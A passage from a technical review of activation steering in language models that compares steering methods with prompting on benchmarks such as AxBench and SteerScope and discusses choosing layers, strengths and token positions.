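or 0 if any grade is 0. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give some real examples. They steered a model towards alcohol and asked how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave this a 2 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency, so the score is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. A model steered towards China was asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama, and wrote a guide to Beijing. Its grades were 2, 0 and 1, so it scored 0. Ordinary averages would have been 1.67 and 1.

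The table shows the average scores of the main methods. LoRA fine-tunes a model using low-rank adapters. LoReFT trains small edits to the activations at several layers.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.637 | 0.714 | not tested | not tested |
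| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

Prompting performed best on average, followed by fine-tuning. Of the steering methods, only ReFT-r1, the vector trained to both detect and steer, came close to fine-tuning. Sparse-autoencoder features did poorly, and difference in means beat them on about 59% of concepts.

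The gap between fine-tuning and steering depends partly on whether LoReFT counts as fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues count it as such, but it changes activations, not the model's weights. Without LoReFT, fine-tuning's lead over ReFT-r1 shrinks considerably, and at layer 20 of the larger model ReFT-r1 scored slightly higher than LoRA.

AxBench also tests how well each method detects a concept in a text. Difference in means was the best detector, with an average score of 0.942 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But its average steering score was only 0.239 out of 2, which shows that a method can detect a concept well and still be poor at making the model express it.

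### The dispute over sparse-autoencoder features

Wu and colleagues suspected that sparse-autoencoder features performed poorly partly because of their labels. Automatically written labels often describe particular tokens rather than broader ideas.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that a feature that responds to a concept in the input doesn't necessarily promote it in the output. For example, one feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 was active on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no visible effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary".

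They therefore gave each feature an output score. To compute it, they ran the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," while amplifying the feature. The score is high if amplifying the feature makes one of the 20 tokens most closely associated with its decoder direction likely to come next. Computing the score takes one forward pass and no labelled data.

When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, they obtained AxBench scores of 0.546 at layer 20 of the 9-billion-parameter model and 0.470 at layer 31. These are about three times the scores that Wu and colleagues reported. Without the filter, Arad and colleagues obtained 0.293 and 0.387, so filtering accounts for about 70% of the increase over Wu and colleagues' scores at layer 20 and a quarter at layer 31.

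Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher because they used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The order of averaging may matter as well. Wu and colleagues computed a harmonic mean for each answer, while Arad and colleagues averaged each grade over five answers before taking the harmonic mean. For example, one answer might have grades of 2, 0 and 2 for concept, relevance and fluency, and another 0, 2 and 2. Both score 0 under Wu and colleagues' method. Under Arad and colleagues' method, the average grades are 1, 1 and 2, which gives a score of 1.2.

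The filtered averages also leave out every concept whose feature failed the test. This makes the comparison with other methods unfair, because they were scored on all 500 concepts, though the filtering is reasonable for someone looking for features that steer well.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen tried replacing the labels with topic tags, such as "baseball", that users had given their questions on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They looked for features that were active mainly in posts with a given tag, kept up to 50 matches per forum, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. For several forums, steering scored about as well as the LoRA baseline in AxBench, but still below prompting.

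Jørgensen and Hansen claim in their subtitle that sparse autoencoders "*can* outperform simple baselines", but their evidence is indirect. They took the LoRA scores from AxBench, where the adapters had to express different and often more awkward concepts. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so the new concepts may have been easier. Easier labels don't explain everything, because feature steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept grade alone. Features with the original labels still did about as badly as in AxBench, and a similar attempt with Llama 3.1 8B failed.

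Both replies make a good case that AxBench underestimated the best features. Neither shows that a sparse autoencoder is a good choice for an arbitrary concept, since it may have no suitable feature. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than for products.

### Steering that beats prompting on AxBench

Other researchers responded by building better steering methods. Heyman and Vandeputte's Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) learns from prompted runs how strongly to steer each token. The table gives AxBench scores for PSR and for constant vectors trained the same way. All single-layer methods steer at layer 20.

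| Method | Training objective | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | none | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| One-layer PSR | probability of the response | 0.618 | 0.667 |
| One-layer PSR | match prompted activations | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| One-layer constant vector | match prompted activations | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| All-layer PSR | probability of the response | 0.690 | 0.827 |
| All-layer PSR | match prompted activations | 0.871 | 1.120 |
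| All-layer constant vectors | match prompted activations | 0.783 | 1.053 |

All-layer PSR beat prompting on both models when it was trained to match the activations that prompting produces. HyperSteer, the network that generates a vector from a description, also beat prompting on both models, though narrowly, scoring 0.742 and 1.091. Steering at every layer made more difference than varying the strength by token. Constant vectors at all layers nearly matched prompting on the larger model and beat it on the smaller one.

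PSR outscored prompting because it expressed the concept more strongly, but on the 2-billion-parameter model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the instructions. This loss may not show in the harmonic mean, since a higher concept grade can more than offset a lower relevance grade as long as neither is zero.

Heyman and Vandeputte also steered three other models towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They adjusted each method's strength until its answers were as coherent as those from prompting, and a judge then graded how strongly the answers showed the traits, from 0 to 100. The activation-matching version of all-layer PSR scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 on the three models, compared with 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6 for prompting. Difference in means at one layer scored no more than 35 on any of them.

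### SteerScope

To detect side effects, AxBench measures only relevance and fluency, so a method could score well even if it ruined the model's arithmetic. Yang and colleagues introduced SteerScope in October 2026. It uses a broader set of 15 metrics to compare 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models and 500 concepts.

One metric is the judge's grade for the target concept. Eleven measure side effects:

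- relevance and fluency, as in AxBench
- general knowledge, language understanding and mathematics
- exact compliance with formatting instructions
- truthfulness and two kinds of social bias
- compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones

The other three metrics are how well the effect carries over to other languages, how much training data the method needs, and how much its results depend on the choice of examples.

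To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each metric's loss by the length of its scale and average the eleven results. For example, if relevance falls from 1.9 to 1.4 on a scale of 0 to 2, accuracy on the knowledge test falls from 60% to 57%, and nothing else changes, the composite is (0.25 + 0.03) / 11 ≈ 0.025. The composite can therefore be small even when one ability is severely damaged.

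Plotting composite side effects against the concept grade at different steering strengths gives a curve for each adjustable method. These curves generally rise, because stronger steering produces more of the concept and more side effects. At the strength with the best AxBench-style score, all-layer PSR raised the concept grade by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one. Its composite side effects were 0.11 and 0.12, so the metrics fell by more than a tenth of their scale on average.

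No activation method achieved a higher concept grade than Prompt Steering, the version of prompting in which a language model writes the prompt, without greater composite side effects. To check whether this depended on weighting the metrics equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. When they drew uniformly from all possible combinations, no competitor beat Prompt Steering on both concept grade and side effects in 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger. When they favoured weights concentrated on a few metrics, the figures fell to 89% and 92%. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a steering method that beats Prompt Steering on both measures.

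All-layer PSR can still be preferable to prompting for those willing to accept its side effects, because it can express the concept more strongly than Prompt Steering, which occupies a single point on the graph. More forceful prompts can also do this, with different side effects. On 50 concepts in the larger model, a fixed instruction to mention the concept even if it made no sense raised the concept grade by 1.45, compared with 1.41 for all-layer PSR, but it reduced relevance by 0.51 points, compared with 0.20 for PSR.

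Methods that compute a direction from activation statistics mostly had worse trade-offs than trained methods, and some of the more elaborate ones hardly worked. On the same 50 concepts in the larger model, ODESteer raised the AxBench-style score by 0.04 and Spherical Steering raised it by 0.02, while a control vector computed from randomly shuffled labels raised it by 0.03. These methods might do better at other layers or with other settings.

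Prompting also has the advantage of needing no training examples. When Yang and colleagues cut the training data to 24 examples per concept, all-layer PSR's gain in the AxBench-style score was 0.63 on the smaller model and 0.91 on the larger, below Prompt Steering's 0.79 and 1.06. The low-rank adapter's gain on the larger model was only 0.09. None of the 23 methods merges the weights of several models, so SteerScope provides no comparison between steering and weight merging.

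### What survives in other languages

Yang and colleagues trained the methods on English data and then gave the models matching instructions in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how much each method raised the concept grade (out of 2), averaged over the four languages other than English. Retention is the gain in overall score in those four languages divided by the gain in English.

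| Method | 2B: English | 2B: other languages | 2B: retention | 9B: English | 9B: other languages | 9B: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Steering | 0.96 | 1.03 | 100% | 1.08 | 1.08 | 95% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 92% | 0.82 | 0.99 | 94% |
| All-layer PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 92% | 1.41 | 1.42 | 96% |
| One-layer PSR | 0.78 | 0.66 | 82% | 1.22 | 1.15 | 93% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 46% | 0.46 | 0.54 | 88% |

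These methods kept almost all of their concept gains. One-layer PSR on the smaller model kept the least, about 85%. FLAS, which isn't in the table, did much worse on that model, falling from 1.06 to 0.47.

The low retention for difference in means on the smaller model therefore comes from less relevant and less fluent answers, not from a weaker effect on the concept. In English, steering reduced relevance by 0.27 points and fluency by 0.26, while in the other languages it reduced them by 0.61 and 0.58. For a product with users in several languages, a test of the target behaviour alone would miss these losses.

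### How much depends on the judge, the models and the layer

GPT-4o-mini grades the answers in both benchmarks for concept, relevance and fluency. In a check by Wu and colleagues, five people each graded 30 answers. The judge's grades had a correlation of 0.58 with people's, compared with 0.57 between people. The judge is thus about as good as one more human grader, but neither agrees closely with other graders. Averaging thousands of grades removes most random error, but not any preference the judge has for one method's style.

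Jørgensen and Hansen found several answers where the judge seemed to miss the concept. For example, they steered a model towards cavalry and asked it to rewrite "The chicken is ready to eat" less ambiguously. The answer began with a horse that was ready to eat, yet got a 0 for the concept. It got a 1 for both relevance and fluency, so a concept grade of 1 would have raised its overall score from 0 to 1. If the judge misses concepts more often in the distorted text that steering can produce, AxBench underestimates steering. A small trial with students found no clear bias of this kind.

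SteerScope's measurements of side effects depend less on model judges. Seven of the eleven metrics compare outputs with known answers or use fixed rules. GPT-4o-mini scores relevance and fluency, and Llama 3.1 8B scores the two metrics on harmful and harmless requests.

The main comparisons all use Gemma 2 models from 2024 with at most 9 billion parameters. In AxBench, prompting scored about 50% higher on the larger model than on the smaller one, while LoRA scored slightly lower on the larger model. If larger models keep getting better at following prompts, it will be harder for steering to match prompting, but two sizes from one family are not enough to establish a trend.

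SteerScope applies every single-layer method at layer 20 in both models, which is 77% of the way up the smaller model but only 48% up the larger one. Differences between the two models may therefore partly reflect depth. In AxBench, difference in means scored 0.297 at layer 10 of the smaller model and 0.178 at layer 20, so SteerScope may underrate the method on that model. The fixed layer doesn't affect prompting or all-layer PSR, which gives them an advantage over methods that might work better at another layer.

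### Steering, prompting and both in summaries

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) avoided some of these limitations. They tested 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters, on summarizing chats, news and scientific papers. They computed difference-in-means vectors from 100 pairs of texts and added them at middle to late layers, chosen by rule of thumb. They scored the summaries with classifiers and other automatic measures rather than a judge model.

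The table compares steering with prompting in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles. Sentiment scores range from −1 to 1, and lower reading-difficulty scores mean simpler text.

| Property | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering, α = 1 | Steering, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
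| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Steering had about the same effect as a prompt at α = 1, but a much larger effect on topic and sentiment at α = 2. In larger models, steering and prompting were about equally effective.

These results look far better for difference in means than AxBench's do, probably for two reasons. Sentiment and simplicity can affect a whole text without making it irrelevant, whereas an unrelated concept is harder to fit into an answer. The table also shows control and quality separately, while AxBench combines them in one score.

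Prompting hardly affected text quality, but steering reduced it substantially in every model when the strength α went beyond 2 in either direction. Larger models lost less quality. As α increased, the models first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that weren't in the article, and then repeated words associated with it. Toxicity, which safety training discourages, barely rose before the text broke down. Braun and colleagues also tried leaving tokens unsteered when their activations already lay beyond the average positive example, which preserved more quality but weakened the steering effect.

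Combining moderate steering with a prompt for the same property gave the best trade-off. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a prompt moved average sentiment to about 0.5, while steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 for a similar shift. Adding the prompt increased the damage at any given strength, so the combination's advantage comes from needing less steering. The automatic measures may miss subtle fabrications, and all the texts were in English.

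Heyman and Vandeputte obtained a similar result with formatting instructions, which a script can check exactly. Across four models, prompting alone produced the requested format 72% of the time on average. Adding one-layer PSR to the prompt raised this to 88%, while average coherence fell from 87 to 84 out of 100.

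## Sweeps over layer, number of layers, strength and token position

To use a steering vector, an engineer has to choose how many layers to steer, which ones, at which token positions and how strongly. The best settings differ between behaviours and models, so researchers usually run a sweep, in which they try many combinations, score the model's answers to a set of validation questions and keep the best combination. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) swept 22 layers at five strengths, which takes 110 runs for each behaviour in each model.

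Each setting in a sweep needs its own run, in which the model answers the whole set of questions and, for free text, a judge grades the answers. When Robertson and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B, generating 100 answers took about five minutes on two GPUs. At that rate, trying nine strengths at each of the model's 80 layers would take 720 runs, or 60 hours, for one behaviour. Steering several layers at once adds many more combinations, since a model with 32 layers has 4,960 possible sets of three.

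The first searches were informal. The 2023 forum post *Activation adding experiments with llama-7b* describes trial and error followed by an automated search over layers and multipliers. Steering at early layers had no effect or produced nonsense, and steering at later layers with a high multiplier worked best. When activations from a text about baguettes and croissants were mixed in at layer 25 of 32, the model completed "The capital of Germany is" with "Paris".

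### From no effect to broken text

As α rises from zero, a steered model's answers usually hardly change at first. The behaviour then appears over a useful range in which the text stays readable, and at higher values the text breaks down. The vector may already have an effect in the first stage. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that the probabilities of the relevant words can rise but still be too low for the words to turn up in sampled answers.

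*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering made some models repeat one word, as in "contentment contentment", and made others incoherent, while Qwen 2.5 switched to Chinese. Perplexity was high for the incoherent text, reaching more than 2,400 in Qwen 2.5, but not for the repetition, because a repeated word is easy to predict. A sweep that checks quality by perplexity alone could therefore select a strength that makes the model repeat itself.

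The useful range can also end abruptly. For most combinations of layer and strength, Hundia and colleagues found that either very few of the 32 answers were disfluent or a large majority were. They discarded the mostly disfluent combinations before choosing a strength, because a judge asked to grade hallucination may give nonsense a high grade.

To choose the strength α, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest value at which the text hasn't degenerated, then picking the value below it that gives the strongest expression of the concept while keeping the loss of quality within a set limit. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* similarly picks the setting with the strongest effect among those where fluency and relevance both exceed 85%. Robertson and colleagues instead average a concept grade and a coherence grade, each from 0 to 100. This measure is lenient,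 because a perfectly coherent answer that doesn't express the concept at all scores 50.

### Making strengths comparable across layers

A raw strength chosen for one layer may not suit another, because activation norms grow with depth. *Angular Steering* reports that this growth was roughly exponential in every model it tested, though the rate differed even within one model family. *Selective Steering* (2026) found that norms in Qwen 2.5 7B grow quickly in the early layers, stay stable in the middle and rise steeply near the output.

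One solution, described earlier, is to express the push as a fraction of each activation's length. Another is to leave the difference in means at its natural length, as Hundia and colleagues do. Setting α = 1 at any layer then moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average activation with it. Neither scale determines which value to use, and Aparin and Gaintseva note that their results give no automatic rule for setting an activation's length in a new model, layer or task.

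Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, train the strength α together with the direction v. They start α in proportion to √n, where n is the number of entries in an activation, and the entries of v at a typical size proportional to 1/√n. The entries of αv therefore start at a similar size in small and large models. The learning rates for α and v scale with n in the same way as their starting values. The engineer tunes these starting values once for each layer of a model instead of searching for a strength for every new vector.

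This work also explains why supervised steering vectors scored surprisingly close to zero on AxBench, which is that they had been trained with α fixed at 1. The table shows AxBench scores, on a scale of 0 to 2, for vectors trained with the same objective but different treatments of α.

| Treatment of α | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 in training | 0.072 | 0.024 |
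| Random in training, chosen by a search afterwards | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Learned with the direction | 0.736 | 0.821 |

### Choosing layers from the training activations

Hundia and colleagues tested whether d′, a measure of how well the two groups of training activations separate along the steering direction, can replace most of the sweep over layers. Computing d′ needs no extra forward passes, because the activations were already collected to make the vector. They tried five steering strengths at only the layer with the highest d′, or at each of the top three layers in turn, which takes 5 or 15 runs instead of 110.

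They measured success by the share of the full sweep's gain that the shorter search recovered:

(selected − unsteered) / (best − unsteered)

For example, Llama 3.1 8B gave the hallucinating answer to 36% of multiple-choice questions without steering, 66% with steering at the best of the three layers, and 80% with steering at the best layer in the full sweep. The best of the three layers therefore produced (66 − 36) / (80 − 36), or 68%, of the full sweep's increase.

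The study covered five behaviours in three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters. In multiple choice, steering at the layer with the highest d′ recovered a median of 83% of the gain, and the best of the top three layers recovered 97%. For free text, the study used three versions of the vector, taken from different tokens. The table gives average scores over the 15 combinations of model and behaviour, on scales from 0 to 1. The first row shows the share of answers that match the behaviour, and the other rows show a judge's grades.

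| Test, and source of the vector | Unsteered | Top layer, 5 runs | Best of top three, 15 runs | Full sweep, 110 runs | Median share of gain, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 100% |
| Free text, last token of the prompt | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 90% |

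The short search does slightly worse by average than by median. Its average gains were 88%, 92%, 90% and 72% of the full sweep's, because it failed badly in a few cases. For example, with vectors from the last response token, it raised hallucination in Qwen 3.5 9B only from 0.13 to 0.19, while the full sweep reached 0.48. The short search is still worthwhile for the other three kinds of vector, where it recovered about nine tenths of the gain with a seventh of the runs.

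It is less clear how much d′ helped, because the main comparison is with the full sweep, not with three layers picked at random or from the middle of the model, which might also have done well. *TopoSteer* (2026) compares ways to choose layers in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Averaged over six tests, two random layers scored 83.0 out of 100, the existing method LayerNavigator scored 83.1, and TopoSteer itself scored 83.9.

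When a layer is chosen by its results, its advantage over other layers may be partly luck. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this problem. Its sparse-autoencoder directions for Llama 3.3 70B came from layer 50, but adding them at layer 33 gave better results, perhaps because more layers remained to process the change. Hundia and colleagues avoid part of the problem by choosing settings on validation questions and reporting scores on separate test questions. But they had only 50 multiple-choice test questions per behaviour, so a difference of 0.02 between scores is a single question.

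They also tested whether activations could show if steering had worked on a particular input, by running the finished answer through the unsteered model and checking whether its activation lay on the positive side of the midpoint between the two training groups. In multiple choice, this check had correlations of 0.92 to 1.00 with the actual answers for the three behaviours with high d′, but it was close to chance for survival instinct and sycophancy, whose d′ was low. In free text, its results were inconsistent across behaviours, models and vectors. So d′ can help to choose a layer for a behaviour, but a person or a judge model still has to check individual free-text answers.

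### Searching with a budget of 50 runs

Robertson and colleagues searched over layer and strength together, considering all layers and nine strengths from 0.5 to 4.5. They gave each search 50 runs and covered 20 concepts in three models. The search used tree-structured Parzen estimation, which picks each new setting to resemble those that have scored well so far more than those that have scored badly. In Gemma 3 27B, the search needed about 15 runs on average to beat a grid that sampled layers at fixed intervals.

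They then restricted the search to the 15 layers where the training differences agreed most at the last token of the prompt. The average number of runs needed to reach 95% of the best score fell from 13.7 to 8.2, while the best score itself changed by only 0.16 points out of 100. The restriction noticeably lowered the score in 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept. For the Golden Gate Bridge in Gemma 2 2B, agreement peaked in the early layers but the best settings were at layers 24 and 25, so the restricted search scored 9 points lower. Adding the 15 layers where differences averaged over the response agreed most fixed this case and halved the number of failures.

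The 95% target is easier to reach than it sounds, because a fluent answer without the concept already scores 50. If a concept's best score is 60, its target is 57, which steering can reach while it still has little effect. The table shows the best scores for six of the concepts, with the layer and strength that produced them.

| Concept | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
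| Professional tone | 92.9 (layer 2, α = 3) | 92.9 (layer 49, α = 2) | 93.5 (layer 5, α = 1) |
| Hedging | 89.1 (layer 25, α = 3.5) | 91.3 (layer 33, α = 3.5) | 90.3 (layer 44, α = 2.5) |
| Hallucination | 72.7 (layer 15, α = 2) | 91.3 (layer 42, α = 3) | 84.6 (layer 29, α = 2.5) |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 61.4 (layer 24, α = 3.5) | 81.9 (layer 34, α = 4.75) | 66.1 (layer 34, α = 4) |
| Self-deprecation | 57.2 (layer 17, α = 1.5) | 76.2 (layer 30, α = 3) | 62.6 (layer 27, α = 3) |
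| Evil | 55.3 (layer 17, α = 2.5) | 79.8 (layer 37, α = 2.5) | 59.9 (layer 30, α = 2) |

Robertson and colleagues argue that using one layer for all concepts, as AxBench does, can make steering look worse than it is. The scattered best layers in the table support this argument, but the best layers for most concepts were closer together. In Gemma 3 27B, 16 of the 20 best layers lay between 28 and 34, near the middle of the model. The professional tone may not be a real exception, because ordinary answers are already fairly professional and steering at almost any layer might score well.

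They explain difficulty by granularity, which they define as the average cosine between training differences that share a question, divided by the average over all pairs. High granularity means that the concept's direction changes from question to question, so one averaged vector is a compromise. Granularity tended to be high for specific concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or numbers, and low for broad ones, such as hedging and moralizing. Its correlation was −0.46 with the best score and 0.44 with the number of runs needed, so it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

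Some of the rest may come from the judge. When Gemma 3 27B followed prompts for self-deprecation or apathy, its answers averaged 48 and 46 for coherence, while those for most other concepts averaged around 80 to 90. Steering scored higher than the average prompt on both concepts. Perhaps the judge scores constant apologies or indifference as incoherent. If so, no choice of layer or strength would give a high score.

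### Why pushes at several layers add up

Steering at two layers usually pushes the model harder than steering at one, even if α stays the same. Because each layer adds its update to the residual stream, the difference in means at the next layer is

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + the average difference in layer k's updates

Neighbouring layers have similar steering vectors. If an engineer adds vₖ at one layer and vₖ₊₁ at the next, the residual stream therefore contains roughly 2vₖ, plus any changes the added vectors cause in the layers' outputs.

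Suppose an engineer adds K vectors of length 1 and the cosine between any two of them is c. Their sum has length

√(K + K(K − 1)c)

*Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (Nelwan and Wicaksono, 2026) measured an average cosine of 0.65 between the vectors at the most effective layers of Llama 3 8B. With c = 0.65, the total push is as follows.

| Number of layers K | α = 1 at each layer | α = 1/√K | α = 1/K |
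|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.82 | 1.28 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 1.52 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 4.24 | 1.90 | 0.85 |

Dividing by √K keeps the size of the total constant only if the vectors are perpendicular, and dividing by K does so only if they are parallel. This calculation is a rough guide because it ignores how the layers respond to the added vectors and how activations grow with depth. A more exact approach would add the full vector at the first steered layer and only the difference vₖ₊₁ − vₖ at each later layer, so that nothing is added twice.

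Nelwan and Wicaksono compared steering strengths of α = 1 and α = 1/√K, where K is the number of layers steered. They steered six traits in Llama at the four layers that had worked best individually, and measured the probability of the trait's answer to yes-or-no questions. At α = 1, the probability fell by 4 percentage points on average and perplexity rose by 143. At α = 1/√4, the probability rose by 10 points and perplexity rose by 3.

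Perplexity rose by more than 100 in 942 cases, and 915 of these came from steering Llama at full strength towards a desire to create allies. Of those 915 cases, 30 involved steering three layers, 261 four layers and 624 five layers.

### One layer or all of them

The best evidence for steering at many layers comes from Heyman and Vandeputte, who compared one-layer and all-layer versions of the same methods. Steering at all layers did better on AxBench and in their test of evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The table shows the judge's grades in the second test, from 0 to 100, averaged over the three traits and three models. It gives them at steering strengths where coherence is either the same as with prompting or lower, at 80 out of 100. All the vectors except those from difference in means were trained to match the activations that a prompt produces.

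| Method | At prompting's coherence | At a coherence of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 31 | 57 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 52 | 80 |
| PSR, one layer | 67 | 91 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 90 | 98 |
| PSR, all layers | 91 | 98 |
| Prompting | 86 | – |

One-layer steering can produce these traits strongly, but it reduces coherence more than all-layer steering does. The gap between one-layer and all-layer PSR is 24 points when the steered text must be as coherent as prompted text, and 7 points when it can be less coherent.

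On formatting instructions, varying the steering strength by token helped more than adding layers. The vectors were trained to make correct responses more probable. Averaged over four models, a constant vector at one layer produced the requested format 14% of the time, compared with 10% without steering. Constant vectors at all layers raised this to 55%. PSR, which varies the strength by token, reached 62% at one layer and 68% at all layers. When the prompt also contained the instruction, PSR reached 88% at one layer and 85% at all layers.

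These comparisons hold coherence or α constant, not the total push, so they show which method gives the user a larger effect but not whether the same total push works better when spread over several layers. It might, because a prompt also changes the activations at every layer. From layer 10 onwards in a small Llama model steered towards sycophancy, all-layer PSR produced activations closer to those under a sycophancy prompt than a differently worded sycophancy prompt did. Steering at one layer made that layer's activations less like the prompted ones than no steering did, though later layers partly corrected this.

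Other results are less favourable to steering at every layer. *First-Order Steering*, which derives its vectors from weight updates, finds that it helps in some models and not in others. *Selective Steering* reports that steering every layer uniformly makes text incoherent, because it also disturbs layers where the two groups of activations don't separate. It therefore steers only at layers where the two groups' average projections onto the steering direction have opposite signs. These results may not conflict with those of PSR, because joint training can learn to steer weakly at layers where steering does harm. It also fits each layer's intervention with the others already in place, so it can avoid adding the same change twice. Adding separately computed vectors at every layer makes neither adjustment.

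### Choosing layers for each input

If the best layers differ between inputs, steering at the same layers for every input has less effect than it could on some of them. Nelwan and Wicaksono measured this loss by trying all 4,960 sets of three layers on each test question, in Llama 3 8B and Aya Expanse 8B. The table shows the average rise in the probability of the trait's answer across six traits, in percentage points, with α = 1 at each layer. It excludes questions where that probability was already at least 99%.

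| How the three layers were chosen | Llama | Aya |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNavigator, same layers for every question | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| Best fixed set on training questions | 25.4 | 15.9 |
| One of two fixed sets, depending on the predicted answer | 30.1 | 20.8 |
| Ranking predicted for each question | 30.3 | 15.3 |
| Exhaustive search on each question, knowing the trait's answer | 32.5 | 21.7 |

The last row is an upper bound, because nobody knows in advance which answer to a new question shows the trait. To approach it, Nelwan and Wicaksono trained a small network to rank the layers from the text of the prompt. But a much simpler method matched the network on Llama and beat it on Aya. It uses a classifier to predict whether "Yes" or "No" shows the trait, then chooses between two fixed sets of layers accordingly.

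The success of the simple method suggests that most of the practical gain comes from correcting for the influence of the answer word, which Tan and colleagues also observed. On every Llama trait, the fixed layers with the best individual effects helped when the trait's answer was "Yes" and tended to hurt when it was "No". These gains may not carry over to free text, which has no such pair of answers. Exhaustive search does show some benefit beyond correcting for the answer word. In all twelve combinations tested, a question's own best layers worked better than those of another question with the same answer.

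Adding layers clearly helped only when they suited the question. In Llama, the unsteered probability averaged 78% over the six traits and all test questions. Steering one, two and three layers raised the average to 87%, 92% and 94% with the predicted rankings, and to 85%, 86% and 82% with fixed layers ranked by their individual effects. Steering three layers at α = 1 is a much stronger intervention than steering one, and the study did not try a single layer at a higher strength, so the improvement from 87% to 94% could come from the stronger intervention.

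A stopping rule added layers from the predicted ranking until the probability of the predicted answer stopped rising. It used an average of 2.6 layers in Llama and 1.8 in Aya, with almost the same gains as steering three layers. No method tested changed the answer to 155 of the 206 questions on which the model strongly favoured the other answer.

### Which tokens to steer

The effects of steering can also accumulate across tokens through attention. Engineers commonly steer either every token or only those in the response. For personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte found no substantial difference between steering only the response and steering the question as well.

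Bao and colleagues steered only a few tokens of the prompt. They did not add the vector to the response tokens, so it affects the response only through attention. The table compares token positions on ten AxBench concepts. The first number in each cell is the best overall score and the second is the best concept grade, both out of 2. The two can come from different training settings.

| Tokens steered | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 32B |
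|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt and response | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.86 / 1.17 | 0.93 / 1.27 |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 / 1.12 | 0.71 / 1.41 | 0.88 / 1.58 |
| First four of the prompt | 0.59 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Last four of the prompt | 0.69 / 0.83 | 0.77 / 1.03 | 1.08 / 1.24 |
| First two and last two of the prompt | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.92 / 1.14 | 1.16 / 1.33 |

Steering the whole prompt inserted the concept most strongly but gave the lowest overall scores. Steering four tokens, split between the start and end of the prompt, gave the best overall scores in all three models. In the larger AxBench test, vectors trained on preferences and applied to four tokens scored 0.803, 0.905 and 1.102 on the three models, compared with 0.698, 1.075 and 1.060 for prompting.

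Bao and colleagues found that the best directions for steering a few prompt tokens differ from those for steering the whole sequence, so an engineer who wants to steer only four tokens needs to train a vector for that purpose rather than reuse an ordinary one.

The choice of which tokens to steer made a large difference on a short arithmetic test with prompts of about 1,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy, with the AxBench-style steering score for the same answers in brackets.

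| Model | Unsteered | Prompting | Four prompt tokens | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 79% | 61% (1.03) | 51% (0.36) | 11% (0.66) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 89% (1.33) | 68% (0.49) | 9% (0.64) |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 97% | 93% (1.47) | 78% (1.04) | 7% (0.75) |

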